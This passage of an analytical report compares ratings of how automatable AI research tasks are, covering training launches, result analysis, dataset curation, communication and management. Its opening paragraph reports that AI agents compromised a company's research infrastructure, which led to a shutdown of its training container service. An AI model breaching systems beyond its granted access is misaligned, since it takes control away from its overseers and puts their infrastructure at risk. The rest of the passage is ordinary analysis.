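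OpenAI also changed its systems shortly before it measured infrastructure work from August to October. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, which gives agents separate workspaces. It then restored the service with many more restrictions. Teams had to rework their procedures, and some agents may have failed because they lacked access or followed outdated instructions. The published rates don't show how often this happened.

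The most likely main cause of this conflict is still that one name is being used for different tasks. The difference between full automation and assistance is probably a second cause. Agents' success rate on small prototypes alone would settle the question. If they also failed most of those, Owen's participants would have been wrong about coding.

### Launching large training runs

Distributed training is the work of running one training job across many chips. None of Owen's eight participants suggested a specific evaluation for it, although two stressed that it was important. Owen notes that benchmarks and research papers cover it less than other tasks, even though it is vital for projects with large compute budgets.

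OpenAI's 35% for launching training runs is therefore unusual evidence, but it covers only part of the task Owen rated. That task also includes allocating compute and investigating hardware problems, which Epoch AI splits between Decide and Run. A single rating for all of this work would be hard to interpret, because an agent could be good at writing the launch script but bad at deciding which team should get the chips.

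Agents may also have a low success rate at launches because people don't want to leave expensive decisions to them. Suppose a 1,000-chip run costs $2 per chip-hour, and an error in its settings goes unnoticed for six hours. The error wastes $12,000. A check that takes $50 worth of a researcher's time pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an error by at least about 0.4 percentage points. She would keep checking even if the agent were right 99% of the time.

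OpenAI said in September that people decide whether to scale systems up. If its classifier counts a required approval as human help, this rule would lower the success rate for launches even when the agent makes no mistakes. The 35% rate is a better measure of the agent's ability if the classifier ignores routine approvals. Small test runs probably need fewer approvals than large ones, so separate success rates by run size would also be useful.

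A benchmark could test part of the work without a large cluster. Its designers could put errors in a launch script, such as a setting that needs more memory than the chips have or a folder name that would overwrite an earlier model, and ask an agent to find them. This test would be cheap to run and easy to score. But it would include only errors the designers already knew about, while the most expensive problems may come from interactions between thousands of machines.

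The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right for launching. There is no benchmark result to compare, and the only company figure may reflect ability, caution or both. The 35% does fit Owen's order within this stage of research, since he rated monitoring as easier and was unsure about the rest.

### What "analyzing results" includes

Owen rated analysis as harder to automate, but two years later models had a 58% success rate on tasks classed as analysis. Models improved in that time, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also define analysis differently. Owen's definition covers interpreting experimental results. OpenAI's September report describes Epoch AI's Analyze category as covering experiments, models, deployment and external work. If the 58% is for that category, it includes summaries of other people's papers and reports on how customers use a model.

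Analyzing one experiment involves several kinds of work. In the sparse attention project, the researcher reads the logs, plots the errors, looks for the cause of the loss on long texts, and decides whether that loss rules out the idea.

| Part of analysis | Question in the sparse attention project | 2024 interview rating | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | How many errors did each version make? | Easier where it is part of monitoring | Claude Opus 4.6 answered all questions about program output in the corrected CORE-Bench |
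| Plotting | How do errors change with text length? | — | Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on its first try |
| Diagnosing a cause | Is it a bug, too little fine-tuning, or the method? | Easier if the cause is a bug, harder otherwise | GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks |
| Deciding what the result means | Does the loss on long texts rule out the idea? | Harder | Agents dropped promising ideas on weak evidence in two research projects |

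Better models have made the clearest difference in reading logs. In 2024, the best agent on CORE-Bench still failed many tasks that only required it to find answers in existing output. Benchmark designers can test this skill easily because each question has a known answer.

Plotting looks equally mechanical, but someone has to choose what to show. Suppose 90% of the test texts are short and 10% are long. If the sparse model makes 2% more errors on the short texts and 22% more on the long ones, and the original model is equally accurate on both, the average increase is

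0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%.

A chart of the average would hide the problem the researcher most needs to see. An agent that draws a correct chart on request may not separate the texts by length unless asked.

Owen's own ratings of diagnosis differ. He lists finding the causes of errors under debugging, which he rated as easier to automate, and working out the causes of a system's behavior under analysis, which he rated as harder.

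P2 gave an example of analysis that mixes counting with diagnosis. Looking through a model's test results, P2 might find that it scored 50% on one subtask, with most of the errors coming from a single behavior. Counting the errors is easier than finding their cause. Suppose 120 of 200 wrong answers involve long documents. If 120 of 200 right answers do too, length doesn't explain the errors. Even if the counts differ, the long documents may also have harder questions. To check whether length is the cause, the researcher would have to shorten the documents, keep the questions the same and run the test again.

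In Anthropic's next-step test, models often improved on a researcher's bad choice but rarely on a good one, which supports rating diagnosis as partly automatable rather than solved.

Owen's proposed test of analysis also combines routine calculation with judgment. An agent would get the results of existing experiments and work out a scaling law, which describes how performance changes as researchers use more compute. Suppose a model's error rate is 8% with one unit of compute, 4% with 10 and 2% with 100. The rate halves with every tenfold increase, so the pattern predicts 1% with 1,000 units. A simple program can fit that curve, but someone then has to judge whether the pattern will continue and whether it is reliable enough to justify a large training run.

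Kirgis and colleagues' two research projects provide the best evidence that deciding what a result means is a separate skill. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, reports that some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the expert reviewers, but that the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day.

So the agents could run experiments, read the results and get useful criticism, but still drew the wrong conclusion about what to do next. Unlike comparisons between benchmarks, this comparison holds the model and the project constant, but it covers only two projects.

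The 58% success rate and Owen's "harder" rating can both be right if researchers mostly delegate the easier parts. The table below uses invented numbers to show how.

| Part of analysis | Tasks delegated | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | 45 | 80% | 36 |
| Plotting | 25 | 72% | 18 |
| Diagnosing a cause | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Deciding what the result means | 10 | 0% | 0 |
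| Total | 100 | 58% | 58 |

If researchers delegated 25 tasks of each kind, the same agents would succeed at 43% overall. In both cases, the agents in this example never succeed at the hardest part, which is interpreting surprising results. A researcher who read only the 58% figure might expect them to interpret such results correctly more often than not.

The way OpenAI scores tasks could strengthen this effect. If the November rates leave out uncertain outcomes, as the September rates did, they probably include more log reading than interpretation. Company records would then be biased toward work with a clear answer, as benchmarks are.

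The evidence suggests that the classifications disagree here mainly because they use one name for different tasks and because AI has improved at reading results. People may also be delegating mostly the easier analysis tasks, but OpenAI hasn't published the mix of tasks behind the 58%, so we can't measure this effect. The figure doesn't contradict Owen's view that deciding what a result means is hard for AI.

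### Tasks that only some lists include

Some activities have a place in one classification and none in another, so a comparison of ratings misses them altogether.

| Activity | 2024 interview list | 2026 task list | CSET's ladder | Agents' success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset curation | Divided between prototype and performance engineering | Build | Conducting experiments, as gathering data | — |
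| Studying other people's work | Mentioned without a rating | Analyze | — | Possibly part of the 58% for analysis |
| Communication | Mentioned without a rating | Communicate | — | 69% |
| Management | Mentioned without a rating | Partly in Decide | Strategy and leadership | — |
| Keeping models running for users | — | Run | — | — |

Dataset curation (choosing, cleaning and combining training data) should probably have its own row. Owen put creating a dataset under prototype engineering and improving one under performance engineering, so the work is rated "easier" or "unclear" depending on whether the dataset already exists. Two of his participants thought generating or curating data was promising for automation. P5 objected that neither sample evaluation tested it, although it takes up a lot of researchers' effort.

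In Owen's suggested test, an agent would repeatedly improve a dataset, and a program would score the model trained on it. The scoring is simple but uses a lot of experiment compute, because each new version of the data requires another training run. A person can read a sample of the data in minutes and notice duplicates or nonsense. This requires no training run, but it doesn't show whether the model will improve. The nearest published rate is OpenAI's 29% for environments, but cleaning a collection of texts is very different from designing a reward.

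Communication, conversely, has a success rate but no 2024 rating to compare it with. P3 and P4 described different kinds of communication. P3 found writing the paper the easiest part of a project, because by then the pieces had usually come together. P4 had to catch up on questions from colleagues whose projects were stuck until P4 replied. An agent can turn finished results into a report, but it can't answer P4's colleagues if the answer depends on a decision P4 hasn't made. The tasks behind the 69% success rate may be mostly reports and status updates, in which case the rate applies much more to P3's example than to P4's.

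Management is the least covered of these activities. P7 said that few projects try to build an automated manager, even though much of the work is communication between people. Epoch AI's Decide category includes allocating resources, and Toner and colleagues put coordinating the work on the highest rung of their ladder. Neither provides a test of whether AI can settle a disagreement between two teams or notice that a colleague has been stuck for a week.

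Supervising agents is a newer kind of management. Owen's participants had little reason to mention it in 2024, but by October 2026 most of OpenAI's researchers ran several agents at once. They had to divide the work, check it and decide which results to trust.

Gaps like these become more important as AI takes over other tasks. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. For example, suppose a researcher spends 8 of her 40 weekly hours on communication and management, and AI halves the time she needs for everything else. Her other work falls from 32 hours to 16, so a task list that omits communication and management would leave out a third of her working time instead of a fifth.
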